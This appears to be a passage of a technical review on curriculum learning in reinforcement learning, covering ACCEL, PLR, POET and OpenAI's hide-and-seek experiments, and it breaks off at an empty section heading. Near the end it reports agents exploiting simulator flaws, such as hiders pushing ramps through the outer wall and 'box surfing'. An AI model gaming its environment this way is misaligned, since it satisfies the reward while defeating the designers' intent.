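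Shin and Alvarez-Melis found much more evidence for easy-to-hard order in *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (September 2026). Their main experiments used supervised learning, and most of the models started from random weights. The 12 tasks included reversing a sequence, completing a string of brackets and working out who owns what after a series of exchanges. They made each task harder in several ways, such as lengthening the sequence or adding symbols, which gave 33 difficulty scales. They tested every scale with three amounts of training, making 99 conditions, and averaged the results over ten runs.

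With a medium amount of training, a schedule that shifted smoothly from easy to hard reached 72.1% on the hardest level, against 66.1% for even mixing. Averaged over all levels, the scores were 79.7% and 79.2%, so the curriculum mostly raised accuracy on harder levels while lowering it on easier ones. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues saw, although the headline results differ. The curriculum is therefore useful mainly when the target task is the hardest level.

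Shin and Alvarez-Melis found that the order itself had an effect. They compared the smooth schedule with the same schedule run backwards, which gives each level the same total training as the forward one. The forward schedule did better on the hardest level in 92 of the 99 conditions. A fixed mix with the same totals did not produce the gains on the hardest level.

They then looked at how practice on one level carries over to a harder one. A prepared model started ahead and also learned faster. Suppose an unprepared model needs a full stage of training to reach some accuracy on the hardest level. According to the fitted averages, a model that has first spent a stage of the same length on an easier level needs only about 0.24 of a stage. Counting the preparation, however, that is 1.24 stages against 1. With a preparation one fifth as long, the total is about 0.98, roughly break-even. (The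 preparation also teaches the easier level, which has value if the target task includes it.)

Shin and Alvarez-Melis found no single rule for when easy-to-hard order helps. They compared four methods: even mixing, a simpler gradual shift from an easy mix to a hard one, and two smooth schedules that pass through the levels in turn. Where a harder level meant more entities, or more kinds of them, one of the two smooth schedules had the best overall accuracy in 26 of 39 conditions. This is only weak evidence for starting with few entities, because two of the four methods would have the best accuracy in about half the conditions (19 or 20) by chance. The 39 conditions are also not independent, because each difficulty scale appears three times. Each added entity, such as a type of bracket or a letter of an alphabet, makes the task harder, and none is a tool, like a box that lets a hider shut a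 door. Shin and Alvarez-Melis calibrated their difficulty scales before using them, so their study could not test what happens when a designer ranks levels by counting entities and gets the order wrong.

Easy-to-hard order helped less when the model had relevant earlier training. Shin and Alvarez-Melis trained a model on nine of the tasks together and then repeated the comparison. After a little of this general training, the forward schedule led the backward one by 13.5 points. After five times as much, it led by 2.3, and its lead over the fixed mix with the same totals fell from 3.9 points to 0.2. One likely reason is that the model had less left to learn. They also fine-tuned three existing language models on science and general-knowledge questions, with difficulty defined by human ratings or by features such as question length. Mixing difficulties evenly gave the best average accuracy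 for every model and every amount of training, and it was best or tied for best on the hardest questions.

The two studies are therefore fairly consistent. A learner that starts from scratch can gain a lot from easy-to-hard order, at least on hard levels, while one that already succeeds at a fair rate gains little and may do worse because of forgetting. In Blocksworld, however, a learner with no early success needs easy levels in the mix but can still fail if it spends too long on them at the start.

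### Conditions for a guarantee

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, prove that easy-to-hard order helps under certain conditions. They study a loop in which a language model answers n questions, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the correct ones. Because the model learns nothing from its wrong answers, this training also depends on early success.

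If the model's success rate is x, it keeps about nx correct answers. Leaving out small correction terms, the theory guarantees that its success rate after the next round will be at least

1 − γ − C/√(nx)

where γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average, and C is a constant that depends on the model and on how certain the guarantee should be. Doubling the success rate doubles the number of correct answers and makes the last term about 29% smaller. A better model therefore gets more training data, which makes it better still, until the gains level off.

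An easy-to-hard curriculum takes advantage of this by starting where x is high. Liu and colleagues call one level easier than another if the model's expected reward on it is higher. They compare a curriculum that works through the levels in order, one per round, with an even mix of all levels in every round. Both use the same total number of questions from each level. The curriculum gets the better guarantee if three conditions hold.

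For easy-to-hard order to help, the gap in difficulty between neighbouring levels has to be moderate. If the levels are nearly equal, the order hardly matters, and if the gap is too wide, skill on one level is a weak predictor of success on the next. In an experiment on finding shortest paths in small networks, the curriculum's lead was usually greatest when the success rate on the easiest level was about 15% to 40% higher, in relative terms, than on the second.

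The curriculum also needs enough questions. In the same experiment, with starting success rates between 35% and 55%, it usually began to beat an even mix at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round.

Finally, the model's initial success rate has to be neither too low nor too high. Self-training without a curriculum raised a small model's success rate from 19% to 36% on simple mathematics questions but left it at about 3% on word problems. A much larger model went from 98% to 97% on the simple questions.

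These are guarantees about the worst case. A better lower limit does not ensure a better actual result, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. Liu and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters on ten types of mathematics question, using the data set's own division into easy, medium and hard. Strict staging beat even mixing on six types and lost on four. The results ranged from a gain of 10.6 points on long additions and subtractions to a loss of 6.6 on finding the nearest whole-number root. A softer version, which drew 60% of each round from the scheduled level and 20% from each of the others, came out ahead on all ten, although several of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. (Liu and colleagues had left out types of question where the difficulty levels were too close together or the schedule made little difference.)

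Parashar and colleagues also give a mathematical argument based on the total number of training samples. In their three-level example, each stage needs about half as many samples as the next, so the whole curriculum needs 1.77 times as many as its last stage. The curriculum saves samples if training directly on the hard level would need more than that. They assume a figure of 1.8 for direct training instead of deriving one, so they give the condition under which a curriculum saves samples but don't show that it usually holds.

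The theory of Liu and colleagues also assumes that, throughout training, the easier level keeps a higher success rate than the next one and the ratio between the two stays within fixed limits. This matters for a designer who orders levels by number of entities. A room with two doors and no boxes breaks the assumption if it comes first, because the hider's success rate there is always zero. Ordered by measured success, a room with eight boxes would come before a room with two, and the room with no boxes would not be in the curriculum. In a maze, the empty room does come first by measured success, and Parker-Holder and colleagues could test that starting point directly by giving ACCEL other levels to start from.

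## Starting from empty rooms: the ACCEL experiments

In its standard maze version, ACCEL generates only empty rooms and adds every wall through later edits. The method also works when it starts from random mazes. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* compares the two versions, making it one of the few direct tests of starting simple in reinforcement learning.

### POET, PAIRED and PLR

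ACCEL combines ideas from three earlier methods. In one of them, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that changed as the walkers improved. A run begins with one flat course and one untrained network. POET then mutates existing courses to make new ones, trains each walker on its own course, and regularly tries walkers on each other's courses, replacing a course's walker if another scores higher there. It keeps up to 20 courses at a time, each with its own specialist walker. A course can be mutated once its walker scores 200, which usually means reaching the far end. To exclude courses that are too hard or too easy, POET admits a new one only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. These limits are specific to this scoring system, so a different game would need new ones.

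Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a level designer that needs no such limits. Randomly placed blocks rarely form anything like a maze, and a designer that earns points when the agent fails will wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, trains a neural network to design levels for two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist. The designer's reward is the antagonist's best return on a level minus the protagonist's average return, which estimates the protagonist's regret. On an impossible level, both agents and the designer get nothing, so the designer has to find levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

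The drawback is that the designer is also a reinforcement learning agent with a sparse reward, since it places dozens of blocks before it gets any feedback on the level. Jiang found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often settled on simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random instead of training a designer, scores how much the agent could still learn from each, and stores the highest-scoring ones for reuse, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) explains. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of picking a stored level as (1−ρ)P_S + ρP_C, where P_S favours levels with high scores and P_C favours levels whose scores are old. An old score may no longer be right because the agent keeps changing.

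In a later version of PLR, the agent trains only on stored levels and plays new ones just so the program can score them. Jiang proves that this change guarantees the agent the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, provided that the score is exact regret and training settles into an equilibrium. The guarantee also applies to ACCEL, but nobody knows whether training reaches an equilibrium, and in practice the program can only estimate regret.

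PLR depends on luck to find levels at the edge of the agent's ability. A random draw is less likely to produce such a level when there are more design settings, and PLR cannot improve a promising level once it has found one.

### One round of ACCEL

ACCEL adds editing to PLR. In the maze experiment it works as follows:

1. The program puts some empty rooms, each with an agent and a goal, into a store that can hold 4,000 levels.
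2. In about a fifth of the rounds, it generates another empty room. The agent plays it without learning, and the program stores it if its estimated regret is high enough.
3. In the other rounds, it picks a stored level by PLR's rule, and the agent trains on it.
4. It then makes five random edits to a level the agent has just trained on. An edit adds a block, removes one or moves the goal.
5. The agent plays the edited level without learning. The program updates the score of the old level, scores the new one, and keeps whichever score high enough.

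Jiang explains that in the mazes, the program edits the levels with the highest estimated regret minus return, where the agent is doing badly. Since an edit can remove a block, some of the new versions are easier than the original and bring a level that was too hard back within the agent's ability.

Nothing in this loop rewards complexity. The levels still filled up with blocks, and the routes to the goal became longer than in PLR's mazes, because the agent soon had little left to gain from bare levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits and tested versions of it on copies of the agent saved at four points in training. All four could solve the version from generation 27, but only the two latest did well on the one from generation 63.

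ACCEL relies on small edits changing regret only a little. If they do, levels a few edits away from a useful one are probably useful too, and random edits are an efficient way to find them. This holds only roughly in mazes, where one block in a narrow passage can cut off the goal and drop the regret straight to zero. Such an edit does little harm, because the program tests each edited level before the agent trains on it.

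### Positive value loss

ACCEL estimates regret by positive value loss, a measure of how much better an episode went than the agent expected. Many learning algorithms, including the one used here, train a second output of the network, V(s), to predict the return from situation s. At step k, the agent's surprise is

δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

where r_k is the reward at that step and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The surprise is positive if the reward plus the new prediction beats the old prediction. For an episode of T steps, the score is

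(1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 )

The inner sum adds up the surprises from step t onwards, and λ, another number below 1, gives less weight to later ones. Taking the maximum with zero discards negative totals, where the agent did worse than expected. The outer sum averages the results over the episode.

If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the agent got after step t minus the return it predicted. Suppose the agent reaches the goal with probability p, earns R when it does, and predicts its true average return, pR, throughout the episode. A success then scores R − pR and a failure scores 0, so the average score is p(1−p)R, which is learnability multiplied by the size of the reward.

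When the agent's value predictions are accurate, positive value loss behaves more like learnability than like regret. On a solvable level that the agent can't yet solve, true regret is high, but the agent predicts no reward and receives none, so the score is close to zero. This makes the score a better guide to what the agent can learn next, but ACCEL may overlook a solvable level because the agent hasn't yet succeeded there by chance.

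However, the agent's predictions are often wrong. If an agent always solves a level but expects to do worse, every episode goes better than predicted, so the level keeps a high score even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Jiang calls the estimate "highly biased" because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be far from the best one.

### Mazes: empty rooms against random blocks

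Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents with each method for 20,000 updates, or roughly 350 million steps, using five random seeds per method. They then tested the agents on 12 kinds of maze not seen in training, with 100 attempts at each. Plain randomization, PLR and one version of ACCEL generated mazes with 0 to 60 randomly placed blocks, while the standard version of ACCEL generated only empty rooms. The table gives success rates with standard errors.

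| Test maze | Plain randomization | PLR | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, empty start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16Rooms2 | 0.53 ± 0.18 | 0.49 ± 0.17 | 0.62 ± 0.22 | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
| FourRooms | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.07 |
| Labyrinth | 0.45 ± 0.23 | 0.55 ± 0.23 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.14 |
| Maze | 0.43 ± 0.23 | 0.54 ± 0.19 | 0.52 ± 0.26 | 0.72 ± 0.24 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

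Both versions of ACCEL clearly beat PLR, but the empty start added only two percentage points, well within the margin of error. It did better on six of the mazes, worse on four and the same on two. None of these differences reached twice its standard error, so even the 30-point gap on 16Rooms2 could be chance. Five runs are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

The advantage over PLR came from editing. In a shorter experiment of 10,000 updates, with every run starting from random mazes, ACCEL averaged 0.79. When Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced its edits with an equal number of new random mazes, the average fell to 0.58. A network trained to make the edits that would raise positive value loss the most did slightly worse than random editing, at 0.74.

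The agents also sometimes solved mazes much larger than any they had trained on. On a 51-by-51 grid, ACCEL's agents reached the goal in 53% of attempts and PLR's in 25%. On a 101-by-101 grid, the rates were 8% for ACCEL with the empty start, 7% for ACCEL with the random start and 4% for PLR, so the starting point again hardly mattered.

A smaller test used a 7-by-7 grid where touching a lava tile ends the episode with no reward. After 1,000 updates, ACCEL's agents solved 49% of levels with ten lava tiles, compared with 30% for PLR. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not run ACCEL from random lava levels, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from starting with an empty room.

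### Walking: gentle ground against random terrain

The walking task gives stronger evidence for starting simple. The agent controls four motors in a walker's legs and earns reward for moving forward, with a penalty of 100 for falling. Eight settings, including stump height, gap width and ground roughness, determine the terrain. The simple start keeps all of them low. For instance, gaps are at most 0.8 wide, while the random generator allows up to 10.

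Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten agents with each method for 30,000 updates and tested each agent 100 times on six kinds of terrain. The scores below are average returns with standard errors, and a very good walker scores about 300.

| Test terrain | PLR | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, simple start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, nearly flat | 304.1 ± 1.8 | 316.9 ± 2.1 | 318.1 ± 1.0 |
| Mixed obstacles | 82.6 ± 8.5 | 163.3 ± 30.9 | 236.0 ± 8.9 |
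| Stairs | 48.0 ± 4.3 | 59.4 ± 10.5 | 91.7 ± 8.9 |
| Gaps | 46.2 ± 11.3 | 49.6 ± 12.6 | 133.3 ± 39.1 |
| Stumps | 7.5 ± 6.4 | 44.6 ± 49.8 | 188.8 ± 10.9 |
| Rough ground | 126.7 ± 7.3 | 211.7 ± 21.5 | 248.9 ± 12.3 |
| Average | 102.5 ± 13.0 | 140.9 ± 23.0 | 202.8 ± 13.6 |

Editing raised the average by 38 points over PLR, and starting simple added another 62. The first gain is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the second is a little over twice its own. Starting simple helped on every terrain except the basic one, where all three methods already did well. About two fifths of the gain from starting simple came from stumps.

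The two tasks probably differ because easy levels are common among random mazes and very rare among random terrains. If the number of blocks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, about one maze in ten has five blocks or fewer, so an agent that starts with random mazes still gets many easy ones. A terrain is as gentle as ACCEL's simple start only if all eight settings are low at once. If the generator draws each setting independently and evenly across its range, about two levels in a billion are that gentle. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that an agent facing random terrain may learn just to avoid falling, without trying to walk.

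The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, though. The generator keeps supplying new levels throughout training, and in the simple version they are always simple, so the two versions of ACCEL differ in which levels they train on as well as in the order. The result supports having a reliable supply of easy levels, but it doesn't show that the agent must see them first.

The benefit also depends on the target task. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained the same kind of agent directly on the mixed obstacles for a billion steps, and it scored 239. ACCEL agents that started on simple terrain scored 236 on the same obstacles after about two billion steps. The curriculum did not improve the final score on those obstacles, but it trained the agents on a much wider range of terrain.

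### The comparison with POET

Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL produced terrain about as difficult as POET's with far less computation, but they give two figures for the saving. One passage puts ACCEL's training at less than 0.05% of POET's simulated steps, and another at less than 0.5%. The settings that Wang and colleagues report fit the larger figure. A POET run had up to 25,200 rounds, 20 courses, 512 trial walkers per course and 2,000 steps per trial, which multiplies to about 516 billion steps. ACCEL's 2.07 billion is 0.4% of that. (This is a rough estimate, because many trials end early and POET needs extra trials to test new courses and swap walkers.)

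POET trains specialist walkers that each need to handle one fixed course, while ACCEL trains a single agent for all terrains. In a separate experiment, ACCEL's agents solved 12% of new levels that met all three of POET's criteria for extreme difficulty, compared with 1% for PLR. On six sets of terrain settings that POET's specialists had mastered, ACCEL's agents had average success rates from 0% to 12%. ACCEL can generate very hard terrain with less computation than POET, but its agents can't yet cross most of it.

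### Later tests of ACCEL's lead

ACCEL's advantage in mazes looks smaller in later work. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found that PAIRED performed about as well as PLR and ACCEL in mazes, car racing and walking after a few fixes, including a bonus for less predictable choices by the designer and the agents. *JaxUED* (2024), which reimplemented these methods, found that even plain randomization was competitive with the leading methods in mazes, unlike in earlier implementations. Part of the original gap between 0.62 and 0.90 may therefore be due to a poorly set up baseline, which Rohde and Plaut also suspected in Elman's experiments.

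Rutherford and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm on random levels and then tried more settings for ACCEL than for any other method. With ten runs each, most methods did about equally well on mazes designed by people. Their version of ACCEL included randomly generated levels in its training, so this result is stronger evidence about editing and scoring than about starting from empty rooms.

Rutherford and colleagues also examined the levels that the methods had stored. Averaged over training, ACCEL's agent succeeded on its stored levels 94% of the time when the program used positive value loss, and 97% of the time when it used another common estimate, which compares the agent's predictions with its best return so far on the level. Average learnability was about 0.01 out of a possible 0.25, so the agent had little left to learn from most of the stored levels. They suspect that the agent's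 poor predictions are the cause, which fits the fact that positive value loss can overrate a level the agent has mastered.

Better scoring seems to help. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) introduces a new estimate of regret that outperformed both usual estimates in mazes, with both PLR and ACCEL. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) keeps ACCEL's editing but also scores levels higher when they differ from earlier ones.

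Even exact regret scores don't prevent the stagnation that Beukman and colleagues warned about. They gave PLR exact scores and a mix of ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones where the agent can't know which way to turn. PLR trained its agents almost entirely on the T-shaped mazes, and the agents did poorly on ordinary ones.

### Why bare levels suit mazes and walking

An empty room works as a starting point because an untrained agent can already reach the goal there, and each added wall mostly makes the task harder. Similarly, a walker on flat ground only has to move forward, and each stump or gap adds an obstacle. In both tasks, the level with the shortest description is therefore also close to the easiest.

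Measurements of the agents support this. Early in training, ACCEL's maze agents could reliably solve only levels with few blocks and short routes, but by the end they could solve almost all levels. Rutherford and colleagues also note that difficulty in these mazes depends heavily on the number of obstacles. When they tested agents on mazes with at most 30 blocks instead of 60, all the methods did about equally well. The number of obstacles affected difficulty less in their robot navigation task, where steering is hard enough that even a nearly empty level can be difficult.

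An easy start can still teach bad habits that a harder course later corrects. In one POET run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle forward without standing up. When Wang and colleagues left it on flat ground for 3,000 rounds, it never changed its gait and scored 309. In the main run, POET moved a copy of this walker to a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then moved it back to the flat course, where it scored 349 with the same amount of training.

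Wang and colleagues also tested a simplest-first curriculum. It began on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a course that POET had solved, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. Given as many training steps as POET, it often solved courses in the lowest of three difficulty classes but fell well short on the harder ones. POET could move walkers between many courses, and when Wang and colleagues turned this off, it too solved none of the hardest class. A single path of increasing difficulty may therefore not lead to the target, even when the simplest level is easy.

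ACCEL has a more basic problem if the agent cannot win on any of its starting levels, as might happen to a hider in an empty arena. The scores then provide no basis for choosing one level over another. Jiang suggests using search methods that divide the possible levels into distinct classes and explore each one, so that training does not depend on the emptiest level being a good place to start.

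## The hide-and-seek experiment and its six stages

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes the best-known hide-and-seek agents, which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained. The agents had boxes, ramps and walls from the first episode, so they never trained in an empty arena. They developed as many as six successive strategies and counter-strategies, each of which is a stage of emergence.

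### The rules

The game runs in a physics simulator, and the program generates a new level for every episode. Each level has 1 to 3 hiders, 1 to 3 seekers, 3 to 9 movable boxes, 2 movable ramps and a random arrangement of fixed walls and rooms. At least 3 of the boxes are elongated, so they can serve as barriers. Not counting walls, a level has between 7 and 17 entities.

An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, or 96 steps, the seekers can't move and no agent gets any reward. This preparation phase gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area, a square 18 metres across, gets −10.

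The agents are spheres that can turn and move in any direction along the floor. They can grab the closest object in front of them and drag it along, or lock it in place so that only their own team can unlock it. The simulator gives each agent the position, velocity and size, rather than an image, of whatever is unobstructed within a 135-degree cone in front of it. Each agent also receives distance measurements from 30 range sensors all around it and the amount of preparation time left.

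Every step after the preparation phase brings +1 or −1, so these rewards are not sparse in the way the maze's are. But agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, and a hider usually gains nothing by dragging a box halfway to a doorway. Baker and colleagues call tool use a difficult exploration problem because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward.

### How the agents trained

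The agents trained by self-play, with one policy network controlling both hiders and seekers. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the agents still reached all six stages but needed more experience.

The policy must handle a varying number of entities. It turns each one into a list of 128 numbers, using one encoder for all boxes, another for all ramps, and so on. A self-attention layer then adjusts each list according to the other entities in view, and the network averages the lists into a fixed-size summary. The network excludes anything the agent can't currently see, but its memory carries information from one step to the next.

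The learning algorithm was PPO, which limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. If l is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximizes the average of

min( l × A , clip(l, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where A, the advantage, estimates how much better things went after the action than the agent had expected, and clip keeps l between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action is 20% more probable than before, the formula gives no further credit for raising it.

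A second network, the value function, supplies the expectation. During training it receives information about the whole arena, including objects and opponents hidden from the agent. When the value function was restricted to the agent's own view, the agents never got past the third stage with the same computing budget.

The preparation phase probably explains much of this. A hider that locks a box at step 50 gets no reward until the seekers start moving at step 96. PPO's advantage is a weighted sum of surprises, like the one in ACCEL's positive value loss, and with the settings used here a surprise 46 steps later has a weight of only 9%. Most of the credit for locking the box must therefore come from an immediate rise in the predicted return, which is easier to estimate accurately when the value function's input includes the positions of everything.

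### Six stages

| Stage | What the agents do | What made it necessary | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run | The basic rules | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes into shelters | Seekers catch hiders that only run | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb over the boxes and walls | Seekers can't move locked boxes | About 100 million |
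| Ramp defence | Hiders lock the ramps far away | Ramps make forts unsafe | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride boxes to the fort | The ramps no longer move | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box and ramp | Any loose box can carry a seeker | Later, no figure given |

In the second stage, hiders use the preparation phase to build a fort by dragging boxes together or against a wall and locking them, then hide inside. They often divide the work, each bringing its own box. Seekers eventually learn to drag a ramp up to the fort and jump in. Hiders defend against this by dragging both ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them before they build, which takes up some of their preparation time.

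Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. OpenAI admitted in its post about the experiment that the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported". In box surfing, a seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the fort. This works because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it.

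The hiders' reward kept falling even after they found the defence against surfing, probably because small teams often run out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The stages took very different amounts of time. Ramp defence appeared 10 million episodes after ramp use, but surfing took another 270 million. For ramp defence, hiders only had to drag and lock ramps as they already did with boxes. Surfing requires several steps in the right order, and the early ones bring no reward unless the seeker completes the rest.

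### Where the order came from

Baker and colleagues drew levels from the same random generator throughout training, with the same range of boxes, ramps and walls, and did not order them by difficulty. The sequence of challenges came from the opponents' changing strategies, as in any autocurriculum.

The ramps, for example, were in every level from the beginning, but they hardly mattered to hiders until seekers learned to use them. After that, hiders had two more objects to lock, so the same level was harder for them even though its design was no more complex.

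The trained hiders also did fairly well in levels with more entities than any they had trained in. Their reward fell gradually when Baker and colleagues raised the number of ramps from 2 to 3 or 4, and when they put 4 to 6 hiders in a team. Extra boxes lowered it more slowly, perhaps because hiders can also use a box to build a fort, whereas a ramp is mainly one more thing to lock.

The designers still strongly influenced what the agents learned. They gave the hiders a head start, let teammates share locks, and guaranteed three elongated boxes. Baker and colleagues found that changing the last two choices could drastically increase the experience the agents needed, and that fewer stages appeared when the levels varied less.

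An early version of the game shows how an autocurriculum can stall. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that the first arenas had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall, then ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They always won, which left neither side anything to learn from. The researchers fixed this by adding outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area.

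That arena took less to specify than a walled one, and it was worse for learning. But it failed in the opposite way to the empty arena that Parker-Holder and colleagues seem to have had in mind, since here it was the seekers who couldn't win. (It also wasn't empty, because the hiders had a wall to carry.)

Competition also doesn't guarantee that agents can learn the next step. In one variant, food appeared at random places inside a central square, and hiders could eat it only while the whole team was hidden. The best plan was to build a fort around the square. When the square's sides were one sixth as long as the arena's, hiders learned this after about 15 billion samples of experience. At one fifth, they needed 45 billion. At one quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. A designer might have helped by starting with a small square and enlarging it, but Baker and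 colleagues don't report trying this.

The hide-and-seek experiment didn't compare the full game with a simplest-first curriculum. It shows that agents can learn complicated strategies without a designed order of levels, but not that such an order would have slowed them down.

### How much experience it took

With the default settings, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach ramp defence. The stage timings add up to only about 110 million episodes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Training took 34 hours, at about 1,100 episodes a second. At that speed, the 380 million episodes before box surfing would take about four days.

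The default batch contained 64,000 chunks of experience, each 10 steps long. Halving it barely changed the number of episodes needed, though training took longer. Baker and colleagues report that training "never converged" with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks. OpenAI's post reports only that these runs didn't reach the fourth stage in the episodes allotted to them, so they might have reached it with more time.

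Batch size probably matters because a larger batch averages over more episodes, so a rare success is less likely to get lost among chance variations, although the experiment doesn't test this. In any case, a failed hide-and-seek run, like Elman's failed networks, may be due to its training settings rather than its levels.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need an "enormous amount of experience". They think this is because the reward is only indirectly related to the behaviour that emerges. A hider is rewarded for staying out of sight and has to learn that boxes can help.

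### Did the skills transfer?

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new single-agent tasks in the same simulator. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents pretrained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
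|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based agents |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
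| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower |

(In Object Counting, only a small added output layer trained on the new task.)

The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had spent millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills are too closely tied to the original game to adapt easily. They suggest the gains on the other tasks came from reusing ways of representing the scene, which is easier than reusing a skill.

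Agents from later stages were not consistently better at the new tasks either. On Lock and Return, performance improved with every stage, and agents from the sixth did 20% better than agents from the first. On Object Counting, agents from the first stage did very well, but those from later stages lost the ability. On the two construction tasks, agents from every stage did about equally well, even those from the first, which had not yet learned to use tools.

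The six stages are therefore limited evidence of general ability. Each stage made the agents better at beating their current opponents, but only some of what they learned was useful in other tasks. The transfer results are also based on just three runs per task, or six for Construction from Blueprint.

### Strategies that depended on the simulator

Box surfing relies on a quirk in how the simulator moves agents. With more realistic movement, the sequence might have ended at ramp defence, as the environment's designers expected. Baker and colleagues also say that this environment allows only limited strategies and that a seventh stage is unlikely.

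Hiders also exploited quirks in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's account, in which hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the arena at just the right angle to send them through the outer wall. This solved the hiders' problem more thoroughly than locking the ramps. An agent under pressure from an opponent will use whatever the simulator allows, so a new strategy may reveal a flaw in the environment.

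### Reproductions and successors

OpenAI released the code for the environment, *multi-agent-emergence-environments*, but not its large-scale training system, which made the result hard to repeat. In May 2024, a user of the code was still asking whether anyone could reproduce the training.

The closest reproduction comes from *SRL* (2023), which introduces a system for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processors. Its developers used the same environment, policy design and PPO settings. Their agents went through the first four stages in the same order, reaching ramp defence up to five times as fast as OpenAI had reported. None of the other systems the developers tried could handle training on this scale. They report nothing beyond the fourth stage, so their work doesn't confirm surfing. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum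 Learning* (2023) also reports four stages, in a simpler room with one box and one ramp.

*SRL* also doubled the size of the arena without lengthening the episodes. With the same computing power, the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. They had to search a larger area for objects in the same preparation time. The bigger arena was emptier, with more open floor around its objects, and it was harder to learn in.

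Simulation has become much faster. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues rebuilt the environment to run at over 1.9 million steps a second on a single graphics processor (*An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, 2023). At that speed, simulating 31.7 billion steps would take less than five hours, not counting the time to train the networks.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) did use a designed curriculum in their partial replication, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They let the agents fly, removed the ramps and added a reward for blocking a door or window. Their hiders worked through four levels of increasing difficulty, with one movable object for each opening. These hiders learned to barricade themselves in, while hiders trained without the curriculum only ran away.

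This is weak evidence for the curriculum, because the comparison lasted just 3.3 million steps. OpenAI's hiders needed about 25 million episodes, or 6 billion steps, to start building forts. Kamal and colleagues count those episodes as steps when they claim faster learning. In their main run, the second level began only after 5.7 million steps. If the comparison followed the same schedule, the curriculum's hiders were still on the easiest level when it ended, and their higher reward may just reflect the easier environment.

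The newest successor to the experiment is *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS. In it, a pretrained AI model, whose training has already covered what a ramp is, plays a version with one hider and one seeker. The model sees only generated images of the scene and acts by writing short programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews what happened and adds lessons to its written notes, which start out empty.

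Hiders were building shelters by the fourth round and seekers were using ramps by the tenth, so these strategies took at most 20 and 50 games to appear. The MirroS team warns that this is not a direct comparison of learning efficiency with the 2019 agents, which began with random networks and had to discover what objects do. As in 2019, shelters came before ramps, but the report describes only one recorded run.

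## What happened when the hide-and-seek world was made simpler

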